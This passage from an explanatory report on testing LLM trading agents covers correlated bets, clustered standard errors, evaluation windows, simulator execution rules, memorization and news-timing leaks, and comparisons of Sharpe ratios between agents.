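The measure has two properties that help in managing an account. Doubling every position doubles it, so the owner can divide the total among the positions and see which contribute most. The measure for a mixture of two portfolios is also never higher than the weighted average of their separate measures, so diversification can't appear to add risk. The measure is sensitive to losing streaks too. In US stock and bond data, Goldberg and Mahmoud found that it tracked serial correlation much more closely than did volatility or expected shortfall (the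 average of the worst returns, regardless of their order).

The distribution is hard to estimate from a short test. Goldberg and Mahmoud estimated one for the S&P 500 from the maximum drawdowns of six-month periods in 64 years of daily prices. A 30-day test of an agent gives only one 30-day maximum drawdown, so the tester has to simulate the rest, either from a model such as the random walk or by reshuffling the 30 daily returns. Reshuffling breaks up any losing streaks, and neither method can produce a kind of loss that is absent from both the model and the 30 days.

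## Few assets and the number of independent bets

Thirty daily returns are weak evidence of skill. The same test may include hundreds of trades, but trades in similar assets at similar times tend to win or lose together, so they amount to far fewer independent bets. In one contest of Alpha Arena's Season 1.5, for example, Qwen placed 1,418 trades in two weeks. If those trades had been independent, they might have been enough to detect a modest edge.

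### Correlated positions

Suppose an agent divides its account equally among N assets. Each asset's return has a standard deviation of σ, and each pair of assets has a correlation of ρ. If the agent holds them all in the same direction, the variance of its return is

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

With m uncorrelated assets, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of bets:

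m = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008) derive this formula in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification* and point out that m approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as the agent adds assets.

| Correlation | 2 assets | 6 assets | 30 assets | 100 assets | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
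| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the six cryptocurrencies in Season 1 of Alpha Arena have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, they count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.7), or about 1.3 independent bets. An agent that buys all six is mostly making one bet, that cryptocurrencies will rise. The assumed 0.7 is plausible for large coins. *Crypto Price Similarity* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between the daily price movements of bitcoin and ether from November 2021 to October 2023. A correlation of 0.5 would give 1.7 bets, and 0.8 would give 1.2.

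Stocks move together less, but a portfolio of them still holds far fewer independent bets than stocks. The 30 companies in the Dow Jones index had an average correlation of 0.32 between 2004 and 2007, so Medo and colleagues count an equal investment in all 30 as 2.9 bets.

The formula applies only to positions in the same direction. An agent that buys three of the six coins and shorts the other three cancels most of their shared movement. Its profit then depends on whether it picked the better coins, which is a more informative test than whether the whole market rose.

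### Overlapping holding periods

Trades in one asset are also correlated if their holding periods overlap. Suppose an agent buys some bitcoin every day for 30 days and sells each purchase after five days. Two purchases a day apart share four of their five days, so if daily returns are independent, the correlation between the two trades is 0.8. It is 0.6 for purchases two days apart and zero for those at least five days apart. Across all pairs of the 30 trades, the average correlation is 0.13. Using this average in the same formula gives 30/(1 + 29 × 0.13), or about 6.3 bets, close to the six five-day periods in 30 days.

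Repeated decisions to keep a position add even less to the number of independent bets. In Alpha Arena, Claude decided 443 times to hold its bitcoin, but if it based every decision on the same forecast, they count as one bet.

Correlation between assets and multi-day holding periods can reduce the worked case to a small number of independent bets. Suppose its two assets have a correlation of 0.25, so they count as 2/1.25 = 1.6 independent bets. If the agent makes a new decision about both every two days, it has 15 separate holding periods in 30 days, or 15 × 1.6 = 24 independent bets. Splitting those positions into 600 small orders would not change that number.

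### The fundamental law of active management

In 1989 Richard Grinold linked the number of bets to performance in what he called the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √breadth.

The information ratio is the Sharpe ratio of the returns that the benchmark doesn't explain. The information coefficient is the correlation between the agent's forecasts and the actual outcomes. Breadth is the number of independent bets per year.

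Ronald Kahn, who developed the law further with Grinold, uses roulette to explain it in CFA Institute Research Foundation's *The Future of Investment Management* (2018). A casino that accepts a single $2.5 million bet on even numbers has a 47.4% chance of losing it. If the casino takes 100,000 bets of $25 instead, its expected gain is still about 5%, but the standard deviation of that gain falls from about 100% to 0.32%.

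Investors have smaller edges than casinos. Kahn calls an information coefficient of 0.05 good and 0.10 great, although 0.05 means predicting the direction correctly only 51.6% of the time. He compares a stock picker, who has a coefficient of 0.05 and makes 2,000 bets a year, to a market timer, who has a coefficient of 0.10 but makes only four. After allowing for limits on what each can hold, he gets an information ratio of 0.78 for the stock picker and 0.12 for the market timer. An agent that trades a few similar assets is closer to the market timer.

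The expected t-statistic follows from the information ratio just as it does from the Sharpe ratio:

expected t = information coefficient × √(number of independent bets in the test).

With good skill, meaning a coefficient of 0.05, the expected t over the worked case's 24 bets is 0.05 × √24, or about 0.25. An expected t of 2 requires (2/0.05)² = 1,600 bets, or nearly eight years at 24 bets every 30 trading days. To have a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the skilled agent in the worked case would need a coefficient of about 0.07.

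Qian and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepFund, for testing agents for only 24 days on five US stocks. That gave 24 decisions per stock, or 120 in total. If those stocks were as correlated as the Dow companies, the 120 decisions would amount to about 52 independent bets, and an agent with good skill would have an expected t-statistic of 0.36.

### What the law assumes

The simplest form of the law assumes that skill is the same for every bet and constant over time, that the bets are independent, and that the agent can build the best portfolio its forecasts allow. An agent that cannot go short or cannot add to a position does not meet the last condition. Later versions of the law multiply the right-hand side by a transfer coefficient, which is the correlation between the returns of the actual portfolio and those of the ideal one.

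The main criticism concerns breadth. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, objects that the original law gives no clear way to calculate breadth when assets are correlated. Many practitioners count stocks instead, so they overestimate their expected results. In one of his examples, a single factor drives both the forecasts and the shared movements of 2,500 stocks. Even if that factor is only 5% as volatile as the stocks' individual movements, the 2,500 stocks provide less diversification than 400 uncorrelated ones.

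Skill can also vary over time. Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, show that this variation adds a risk that standard risk models leave out. If the information coefficient averages IC but has a standard deviation of v from day to day, a formula that Menchero credits to Ding and Martin gives a daily information ratio of

IC√N / √(1 − IC² + Nv²).

Suppose an agent makes a new forecast for each of 500 stocks on each of 30 days. With an IC of 0.05, the simple law gives an expected t of 6.1 for the 15,000 forecasts. If v is 0.2, the expected t falls to 1.3, because on a bad day many of the 500 forecasts fail together.

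Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2020), in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, reject the comparison with roulette because a casino's odds are known and fixed, whereas an investor's edge is uncertain and may be negative. All three work for a firm that sells portfolio software, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but their point holds regardless. These criticisms mean that 1,600 bets is closer to a minimum than to a typical requirement.

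### Trades opened on the same day

The DX Research Group (DXRG) has measured how much correlation matters in large groups of trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the two fleets that DXRG built.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026, and still running |
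| Agents | 3,505, all using the same Qwen model | 500 to 599 in total, with 91 to 117 active at once |
| Assets | 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000, at live prices |
| Activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 transactions | 231,638 turns, 14,596 filled orders |

Users created the agents and set their risk tolerance, trading frequency and other preferences. Neither fleet showed any ability to predict the direction of prices.

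The agents often made the same trade. On 1 March, 1,544 of the first fleet's 3,454 active agents bought the same memecoin within one hour. Those purchases provide little more evidence about the agents' judgement than one purchase would, because the profit or loss on nearly all of them depended on the same later price.

Barton and colleagues found that treating every position as independent made their confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Positions opened on the same day share the market's moves that day, so the researchers now treat each day, rather than each position, as one observation.

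The size of this error shows how many independent bets the fleet made. An interval 2.5 times as wide means 2.5², or 6.25, times fewer independent bets, so the 6,400 closed positions in the main DXAP dataset were worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. The dataset covers 47 days, with about 136 positions a day. If every day had the same number of positions, a correlation of only 0.04 between those opened on the same day would be enough to widen the interval this much. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many trades, because the formula multiplies it by N − 1.

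### Clustering by day

To allow for shared moves, a tester can cluster the trades by day. The following invented example has four days with three trades each.

| Day | Returns of the three trades | Average | Sum of differences from the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4%, +3%, +5% | +4% | +7.5 |
| 2 | −1%, 0%, −2% | −1% | −7.5 |
| 3 | +3%, +4%, +2% | +3% | +4.5 |
| 4 | 0%, +1%, −1% | 0% | −4.5 |

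1. Calculate the average return of all the trades, here 1.5%.
2. Subtract that average from each trade's return, and add up the differences within each day. If the trades were independent, positive and negative differences would often cancel. Here they mostly have the same sign on any one day, so they build up.
3. Square each day's sum and add the squares: 56.25 + 56.25 + 20.25 + 20.25 = 153.
4. Multiply by D/(D − 1), where D is the number of days, to correct for having few days. This gives 204.
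5. Take the square root and divide by the number of trades: √204/12 = 1.19%. This is the clustered standard error.
6. Calculate the confidence interval using the t-distribution for D − 1 degrees of freedom, which here means 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average.

The ordinary standard error, which treats the 12 trades as independent, is 0.67%. It gives a 95% interval from just above zero to 3.0%, so the average return looks statistically significant. Clustering the trades by day widens the interval to between −2.3% and +5.3%, which includes zero. Because every day here has the same number of trades, clustering gives the same standard error as treating each day's average as a single observation.

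Clustering can change the conclusion in real tests too. Barton and colleagues divided the DXAP agents into groups by strategy, prompt template and starting date, and no group had a clustered interval entirely above zero. The closest had an average gain of 0.226% per position, with an interval from −0.002% to +0.470%. An interval 2.5 times narrower would have run from about 0.13% to 0.32%, making the group appear to have an edge. The team had earlier retracted two claims that a group was profitable, after checking which days each group had traded on.

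Clustering by opening day does not account for positions that overlap from one day to the next, so a tester whose agent holds positions for a week needs longer blocks. Clustering also needs a reasonable number of blocks, and six weekly blocks give a very rough standard error.

A Sharpe ratio calculated from the account's daily returns does not need to be corrected for trades that share a day, because each daily return already combines all the positions. The correction matters for win rates, average profit per trade and other scores that count trades.

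### More assets and more frequent decisions

Trading more assets or making decisions more often can make up for a short test if it adds enough independent bets. The DXAP positions were worth about 22 independent bets a day, far more than an agent trading one coin could make.

**More assets.** Going from six coins to 100 raises the effective number of bets only from 1.33 to 1.42 if the correlation is 0.7 and the agent buys them all. Adding assets from an unrelated market helps much more, because the effective numbers of bets in uncorrelated groups add together. Such markets can be hard to find. Cryptocurrencies, for example, have become substantially more correlated with stocks since 2020, according to *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025). Correlations also tend to rise in a crisis. Medo and colleagues found that 20 Dow stocks, weighted to diversify as much as possible, were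 equivalent to almost seven independent bets in 1994 but only about two around the crash of 1987.

The forecasts must be independent as well. An agent that ranks 500 stocks by a single measure, such as earnings relative to price, is making one bet on that measure, according to Michaud and colleagues, who note that Grinold and Kahn agree. New assets help only if the agent can forecast them, and an analyst who suddenly has to cover twice as many stocks will probably forecast each one less well.

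Making decisions more often does not increase breadth unless there is new information to act on. Kahn calculates breadth as the number of assets multiplied by the rate at which new information replaces old. In his example, an investor who follows 300 stocks and receives news about 12 of them each week makes 12 × 52 = 624 bets a year. An agent that reconsidered all 300 every week would record 15,600 decisions a year, and one that did so every trading day would record about 75,600, but the breadth would still be 624.

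Faster trading adds independent bets when the agent has fresh information each time and closes its old positions before opening new ones. An agent that reacts to separate company announcements might do this several times a day. One that checks the same price trend every five minutes mostly repeats the same bet, and may pay trading costs to do so. The first DXRG fleet paid 2.3% on each trade, and *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) shows that accounting for turnover costs always lowers the information ratio.

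To check whether the additions helped, a tester can estimate the effective number of independent trades by dividing the number of trades by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. In the four-day example, the ratio is 1.78, so the 12 trades are equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones. Adding a fourth, nearly identical trade each day would raise the count to 16 but leave the effective number at about four.

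## The choice of window and test conditions

Extra assets and fresh news can give an agent more independent bets, but all the bets in a test share the same evaluation window, market path and simulated trading rules. In the worked case, moving the 30-day window by one week can change the return by more than the agent's 6% gain. The move replaces five trading days and keeps the other 25. If the agent's returns on those 25 days stay the same, the returns for the two windows typically differ by 2% × √10, or 6.3 percentage points.

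### Rising and falling markets

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models by having them trade the stocks of 20 large US companies from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Each agent started with $100,000 and made decisions once a day, using prices, company fundamentals and recent news. The agents paid no trading costs. The benchmark portfolio, an equal split of the 20 stocks, returned 0.4%, while the agents' returns, each averaged over three runs, ranged from −2.8% to +2.5%. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat the benchmark, but in the results table eight of the 13 earned more than the benchmark and all 13 had a smaller maximum drawdown. The largest margin over the benchmark's return was 2.1 percentage points, which trading costs could have reduced or removed.

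Chen and colleagues then ranked the models over two other windows. Every agent did worse than the buy-and-hold benchmark from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. Whether the agents appeared to beat the benchmark therefore depended on the window. The ranking also changed between the two windows, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, going from the bottom to the top.

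Wang's agents showed the opposite pattern, because they kept about half their money in cash. So neither study shows how language models in general behave in a falling market. How much stock an agent holds depends on its prompt and its rules as well as on the model, and each study covers only one or two falls.

The list of assets also affects the result. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with lists of different lengths.

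| Stocks on the list | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.6% | −5.7% |
| 10 | +3.2% | +2.5% |
| 20 | +1.9% | −0.4% |
| 30 | −0.5% | −0.9% |

One paper concludes that agents find longer lists of stocks harder to manage. But going from five stocks to ten raised both models' returns by about eight percentage points, which suggests that the added stocks did better than the original five. A benchmark return for each list would help separate the effect of list length from the effect of which stocks were on it.

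### Twenty years instead of six months

Many claims that language models beat the market come from small tests. TradingAgents, a team of role-playing agents, was tested on three stocks over three months, and FinMem, an agent with a layered memory, was tested on five stocks over six months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FINSABER, a backtesting system, to check such claims on more than 100 stocks and two decades of data.

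They first reran FinMem over its original window, October 2022 to April 2023, with two versions of GPT-4o. They also collected results for a window that ended two months later.

| | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as first reported | +61.8% | +36.4% | +4.9% | +23.3% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o mini | +19.9% | +32.5% | +2.8% | −7.1% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | +5.3% | +16.2% | −20.1% | +12.8% |
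| Buying and holding | −20.5% | +43.1% | −13.3% | +21.2% |
| FinMem, two months longer | +34.6% | −10.3% | −18.0% | −22.0% |
| Buying and holding, two months longer | +2.1% | +77.4% | +2.2% | +32.6% |

Tesla was the only stock on which every version of FinMem beat buying and holding. Li and colleagues also point to Microsoft, where FinMem's return went from +23.3% to −22.0% in a test two months longer, as a sign of how unstable short tests are. However, they took the longer result from another research team's paper. An account that was up 23% in April would have had to lose about 37% in two months to end down 22%, while Microsoft's shares rose by about 9%. Most of the reversal therefore probably comes from differences between the two teams' runs rather than the extra two months.

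The 20-year tests are better evidence. For each year from 2004 to 2023, Li and colleagues picked a new set of stocks from the companies then in the S&P 500, including some that later left the stock market. Using today's largest companies, as Wang did, favours past winners, an error called survivorship bias.

With five randomly chosen stocks a year, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinMem lost 0.1% a year, with a ratio of −0.25, and FinAgent, which can also use tools and read charts, returned 4.5%, with a ratio of 0.09. When the stocks were recent winners, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding (14.0% a year against 9.9%), but its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buying and holding. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha.

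Li and colleagues conclude that the earlier advantages came from selective tests. Their evidence supports this for FinMem and FinAgent, but both ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, so the result may not apply to newer agents.

Even 20 years contain few examples of some market conditions. Li and colleagues call a calendar year a bear market if the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%. Only 2008 qualifies, since the index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022. That year, FinMem had an average Sharpe ratio of −0.97 and FinAgent −0.38, compared with −0.28 for buying and holding. The finding that these agents take too much risk in bear markets is therefore based on one year.

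### Rolling windows

A tester with a long record can divide it into rolling windows, each starting a fixed step after the previous one. Scoring the agent in every window shows how much its results depend on the dates. Li and colleagues used two-year windows with a one-year step in their tests of four popular stocks. The first window covers 2004 and 2005, and the second covers 2005 and 2006.

Neighbouring windows share a year, so an exceptional year affects two scores. If yearly returns are independent, the returns of neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.5. Twenty years give 19 such windows, and the average correlation across all pairs is 0.053. By the same formula as for correlated trades, they are worth

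19 / (1 + 18 × 0.053) ≈ 9.8

independent windows, slightly fewer than the ten that fit into 20 years without overlapping.

Smaller steps between start dates produce many more windows but hardly any more information. If a new 30-day window starts every day, a year of 252 trading days contains 223 windows, which together provide about as much information as 7.8 independent ones. Suppose an agent beats its benchmark in 150 of the 223. That is comparable to winning five times out of eight, which an agent with even odds would match or exceed 36% of the time.

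For the changing lists of stocks, Li and colleagues used one-year windows that don't overlap. They report that buying and holding beat both agents, with p-values as low as 0.000003. These p-values are probably too small, because they come from an ordinary t-test, which does not cluster the results by year.

### Start dates and schedules

An agent's results also depend on which days it trades within a window. Many investors rebalance on a schedule, buying and selling to bring their holdings back to target proportions. Two portfolios with the same rules but different rebalancing dates can earn different returns. *Rebalance Timing Luck* (Hoffstein, Faber and Braun, 2020) studied this effect in portfolios of US stocks.

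Their firm, Newfound Research, illustrates it with two investors who make no forecasts and rebalance stocks and bonds once a year, one in March and the other in September. The March investor's share in stocks shrank as prices fell during the 2008 crisis, and she restored it in March 2009, close to the bottom of the market. The September investor still held less than her intended share in stocks when the recovery began.

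Newfound Research's *Quantifying Timing Luck* (2018) compares versions of one strategy that differ only in the day of the month on which they rebalance. Over about 55 years, the best version returned 11.1% a year and the worst 9.6%, so an investor in the best would have ended with about 2.1 times as much money. In a single year, the choice of day typically changed the return by 3.14 percentage points.

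The effect of the rebalancing date on returns, called timing luck, varies with the portfolio. LeCompte's *Rebalance Timing Noise* reports that a mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds returned 8.49% a year from 1922 to mid-2018 when rebalanced in May, and 8.27% when rebalanced in October. Newfound Research's *The Dumb Timing Luck of Smart Beta* (2019) estimates timing luck at 1 to 4 percentage points a year for portfolios of 100 stocks that rebalance twice a year. Timing luck tends to be larger in portfolios that hold fewer stocks or rebalance less often.

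Most trading agents hold far fewer than 100 stocks. Wang's agents decided every fifth trading day, so four other schedules, each starting on a different day, would have been just as reasonable.

Even a few minutes' difference in when an agent runs can matter. In DXRG's fleet, Barton and colleagues compared three pairs of agents that had identical instructions but ran 15 minutes apart. One agent in each pair made money and the other lost it, with results of +$21 and −$88, +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75. An agent that runs 15 minutes later gets different prices and may make a different trade, and the new position then affects its later decisions. Part of each gap may come from randomness in the model's answers. Barton and colleagues note that most of the effects researchers try to measure are smaller than these gaps.

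Investors can reduce timing luck by splitting a portfolio into equal parts that rebalance on different dates. According to LeCompte, using N parts cuts timing luck to 1/N of its size. Someone testing an agent that decides weekly could do the same by running five copies, one for each weekday, and averaging their returns. This requires five times as many model calls, and all five copies still depend on the same market path.

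### The rules of the simulator

A backtest needs rules for when each order is filled and at what price. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Weicheng Xue tests how much these rules affect a ranking by Sharpe ratio. Twelve policies traded the same simulated prices under six sets of rules. In five of the policies, a language model rated each asset from −1 to 1 and ordinary software turned the ratings into trades. The other seven used no language model and included buying and holding, following recent winners, and dividing the money at random.

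The main experiment had two assets and only 12 decisions per test. It covered three kinds of market (calm, volatile, and prone to sudden jumps), with ten price paths for each. Xue ranked the policies by their average Sharpe ratio and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of policies that keep their order minus the share that swap places. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

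| Rules | Delay before an order is filled | Largest share of trading volume | Gap between buying and selling price | Agreement with near-ideal ranking, volatile market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | None | No limit | None | – |
| Default | 1 step | 5% | None | 0.21 |
| Wide price gap | 1 step | 5% | 0.20% | 0.39 |
| Long delay | 3 steps | 5% | None | 0.58 |
| Tight volume limit | 1 step | 1% | None | 0.27 |
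| Harsh | 3 steps | 1% | 0.20% | 0.52 |

In the volatile market, changing from near-ideal to default rules reversed the order of 26 of the 66 pairs of policies, an agreement of 0.21. In the calm market, it reversed only six, an agreement of 0.82. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap slightly (0.00 to 0.52 in the volatile market, 0.48 to 0.94 in the calm one), so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

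The swaps could have changed the main result. Under near-ideal rules in the volatile market, none of the top five policies used a language model, and the fifth allocated its money at random. Under the default rules, four of the top five were language models. The intervals for their Sharpe ratios overlap too much for either ranking to show which group trades better.

Xue traces much of the reshuffling to how often the policies trade. Six of the seven policies without a language model rebalanced at every step, so costs and delays affected them more. Among policies that traded about equally often, the agreement was 0.67. DeepSeek's return even rose under the worse conditions of the default rules, from 5.0% to 7.6%, possibly because some costly trades never went through.

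Harsher rules did not always change the ranking more. The volume limits had no effect because a $100,000 account was far too small to reach them. The default rules and the tight volume limit were therefore practically the same test, and the difference between 0.21 and 0.27 came from the language models giving new answers when the test was run again.

**Why Sharpe rankings changed more than return rankings.** When Xue ranked the policies by return, the agreement in the volatile market was 0.70, with ten swaps instead of the 26 under the Sharpe ratio. Total return depends mainly on the final account value. The Sharpe ratio also depends on the standard deviation, and an estimate of that from 12 returns is typically off by about 20%, even if the returns follow a bell curve.

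A single delayed order can move total return and the Sharpe ratio in opposite directions. Suppose an agent earns 1% on six steps, nothing on five and 4% on one. Its returns add up to 10%, and its Sharpe ratio per step is 0.75. If a delay makes it miss the 4% gain, its total falls to 6%, but its Sharpe ratio rises to 0.96 because its returns vary much less.

The low agreement comes from a short test with two assets and several policies with similar scores. With a fixed set of 11 policies, agreement in the volatile market rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.71 with three or five and 0.85 with ten, although the intervals for these values also overlap. Lengthening the test had a less regular effect. For nine policies, agreement was 0.44 after 12 steps, 0.83 after 30, 0.39 after 60 and 0.89 after 120. On real prices for eight funds and bitcoin, the seven policies without a language model had agreements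 of 0.71 to 0.90.

A tester cannot fix a ranking afterwards by subtracting estimated costs from each score. The share of a policy's orders that were filled and the cost of filling them explained less than 2% of the changes in rank, so Xue recommends rerunning every policy under at least one other plausible set of rules. Testers need to take the same care with the benchmark portfolio, because under the harsh rules, buying and holding earned an average of 2.5 points more if it started with the assets already bought than if it started with cash.

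### Short clean windows and long remembered ones

Testing an agent in many kinds of market requires years of past prices, which a language model may have memorized during training. Using only dates after the model's training cutoff avoids this problem but makes the test short. For example, the training data of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Wang's models, ended in June 2026, about five months before the tests ended in November. Over five months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.5.

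Wang measured the models' memory by asking them how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods, without giving them any data. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. The 2022 correlation varied widely between models and was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

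*Profit Mirage* (2025), a study of agents built on language models, suggests that such memory can account for much of a backtest's profit. According to Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the study's main result was that even the best agents lost at least half their performance when the test moved past the training cutoff, and many were left with no measurable advantage. Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, saw something similar in class, where one group's strategy predicted Nvidia's rise in 2023 almost perfectly but failed just after the model's cutoff.

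But a test that starts after the training cutoff also covers a different market. Nvidia's shares more than tripled in 2023, so almost any strategy that tended to buy them would have done well that year and probably worse in the next. A fairer comparison runs the agent twice over the same period, once with the real names and dates and once with them hidden. Wang did this with 43 pairs of runs. Showing the real names and dates raised the average return by 1.3 points, but mainly because the agents held more stock. It did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts. The model could recall 2022 but did not seem to use that information when trading. Other agents might use it, particularly if they trade a single famous stock.

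An agent's success in an old window is hard to interpret because its model may remember what happened then, but a failure can still be informative. Li and colleagues point out that any leaked knowledge should have helped FinMem and FinAgent in their 20-year test, yet both did worse than buying and holding. Simulated prices like Xue's avoid the memory problem, but success on them doesn't show that an agent can make money in a real market.

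### News that arrives too early

The test's own data can also leak future information to the agent. Many backtests match news to prices by date alone. If a company reports strong earnings at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the New York market closes, the agent in such a test can read the report and still buy at the 4 p.m. price.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a stock for one day after good news about earnings or the company's outlook, and bets against it after bad news. With news matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade in 2026 (a basis point is 0.01%). When it instead traded at the next opening price after publication, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. With equal stakes, the 444 trades in the first version gained a total of 142% of one stake, and the 458 trades in the second lost 31%.

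Headlines published after the close explain the difference. The 178 trades based on them earned an average of 103 basis points when matched by date, more than the rule's entire profit, because the remaining trades lost money.

The same error did not help Wang's agents. Two models earned 1.4 points less when they could read the evening's headlines before deciding, with an interval from 4.4 points less to 1.9 points more. Their orders still went through at the next morning's price, which already reflected the news.

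A tester can check for leaks of future data by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replaying the test. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future data has leaked. Wang tested this check by planting four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs. In every 2026 run, the check's standard days included none on which the agent made a decision, so it missed three of the four kinds, including the next day's return written directly into the prompt. When Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 leaks.

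## Repeated runs, rankings and choosing the best agent

A backtest with no leaks can still give a different result each time someone runs it. Wang compared 54 pairs of runs in which the same model traded the same period, and the two runs in a pair ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart. The only planned difference within a pair was the random seed, which picked the false names in disguised runs. Reruns with the same seed differed by about as much, 5.4 points over 24 pairs, though small changes to the code may explain part of that gap.

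In 2026, the best and worst of Wang's six models were 8.7 points apart. If single runs follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With that much variation, the best and worst of six identical models, each run once, would typically be about 12 points apart. Wang averaged several runs for three of the models, which narrows the gap chance would produce, but much of the 8.7 points could still be luck.

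Barton and colleagues found a similar problem in their fleet, where groups of agents with identical prompt templates differed in profit by about $3,500. They now treat any smaller difference between groups as noise. In a separate experiment, they replayed recorded market situations three times each and required the model to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. On average, the changed choices were neither better nor worse than the others.

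### Run variation and path variation

An agent's result differs from its long-run average for two reasons: the market path it happened to face and the choices it happened to make on that path. If the two effects are independent, the average of k runs on one path has a variance of

σ<sub>path</sub>² + σ<sub>run</sub>² / k.

More runs shrink only the second term, the variation between runs. In the worked case, chance typically moves the 30-day return by 10.95 points. Suppose the path alone would move it by 10 points and the run alone by 4.5 (standard deviations combine by adding their squares).

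| Test | Typical effect of chance on the average return |
|---|---|
| One run | 10.95 points |
| Five runs on the same path | 10.2 points |
| 100 runs on the same path | 10.0 points |
| One run on each of five separate 30-day paths | 4.9 points |

A tester who treated the 100 runs as independent tests would report a standard error of 0.45 points. That figure measures how precisely the runs estimate the agent's average result over those 30 days, and it gives almost no information about the next 30.

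Reruns are still worth doing when the question concerns one period of market history, such as whether a new prompt changed how an agent behaved in 2022. They also keep a tester from giving a model credit for one lucky run.

Another way to reduce variation between runs is to have the model write a trading program once and let ordinary software run it. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaForgeBench* that models placing trades directly made different sequences of trades in each run, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from their answers. When six models instead wrote strategies for 270 requests, five times each, the results were much steadier, and varying the temperature changed each model's average Sharpe ratio by at most 0.008.

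A steady result can still be a poor measure of skill. All the programs traded the same seven assets over the same five years, and the models' average Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. Dividing each model's average ratio by its average volatility gives nearly the same number for all six, between 2.4 and 2.6. This is what we would expect if the programs picked their days about equally well and differed mainly in how often they held the asset rather than cash, because an account invested on fewer days has lower volatility and a lower Sharpe ratio.

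### How often the better agent wins

Suppose the skilled and the unskilled agent from the worked case trade side by side. The skilled agent's expected lead after 30 days is 3.78 points. If their returns have the same standard deviation, σ = 10.95%, and a correlation of ρ, the lead has a standard deviation of σ√[2(1 − ρ)], so

chance that the skilled agent finishes ahead = Φ{3.78% / (σ√[2(1 − ρ)])}.

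This is about 60% if the agents' returns are independent and about 71% if their correlation is 0.8, because most of the luck then affects both agents and cancels out when they are compared.

| Length of test | Independent returns | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days | 60% | 71% |
| One year | 76% | 94% |
| Four years | 92% | over 99% |

The figures in the right-hand column are somewhat optimistic because they are based on a fixed gap in skill, and two agents that hold mostly the same assets have less room to differ.

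A skilled agent is less likely to win a larger contest. If it competes against nine unskilled agents for 30 days, it comes first about 16% of the time if the agents' returns are independent and 27% if their correlations are 0.8, compared with 10% if the winner were chosen at random.

### Testing the difference between two Sharpe ratios

To allow for the luck that two agents share, a tester should test the difference between their Sharpe ratios directly. Jobson and Korkie published the standard test in 1981, and Memmel corrected it in 2003. For independent returns that follow a bell curve, the corrected standard error of the difference is

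√{[2 − 2ρ + ½(SR<sub>1</sub>² + SR<sub>2</sub>² − 2ρ²SR<sub>1</sub>SR<sub>2</sub>)] / n},

with both ratios per period. For daily data, the first two terms dominate. Over 30 days, the standard error of the annual difference is about 4.1 if the agents' returns are independent and 1.8 if their correlation is 0.8. The correlation also shortens the test needed to confirm a true difference of 1. An even chance of a significant result takes about a year and a half with a correlation of 0.8, compared with nearly eight years for independent returns.

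The highest and lowest Sharpe ratios in stocks among LiveTradeBench's 21 agents were about 2 apart. If those two agents' returns had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference over 50 days would be 1.4, giving a t-statistic of about 1.4. The difference would then not be statistically significant, even though choosing the two extremes exaggerates it.

Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, showed that Memmel's version of the test produces too many false positives on realistic data. They simulated pairs of strategies with equal true Sharpe ratios and 120 returns each, so a test at the 5% level should have shown a difference in 5% of the pairs.

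| Simulated returns | Memmel's version | Ledoit and Wolf's method |
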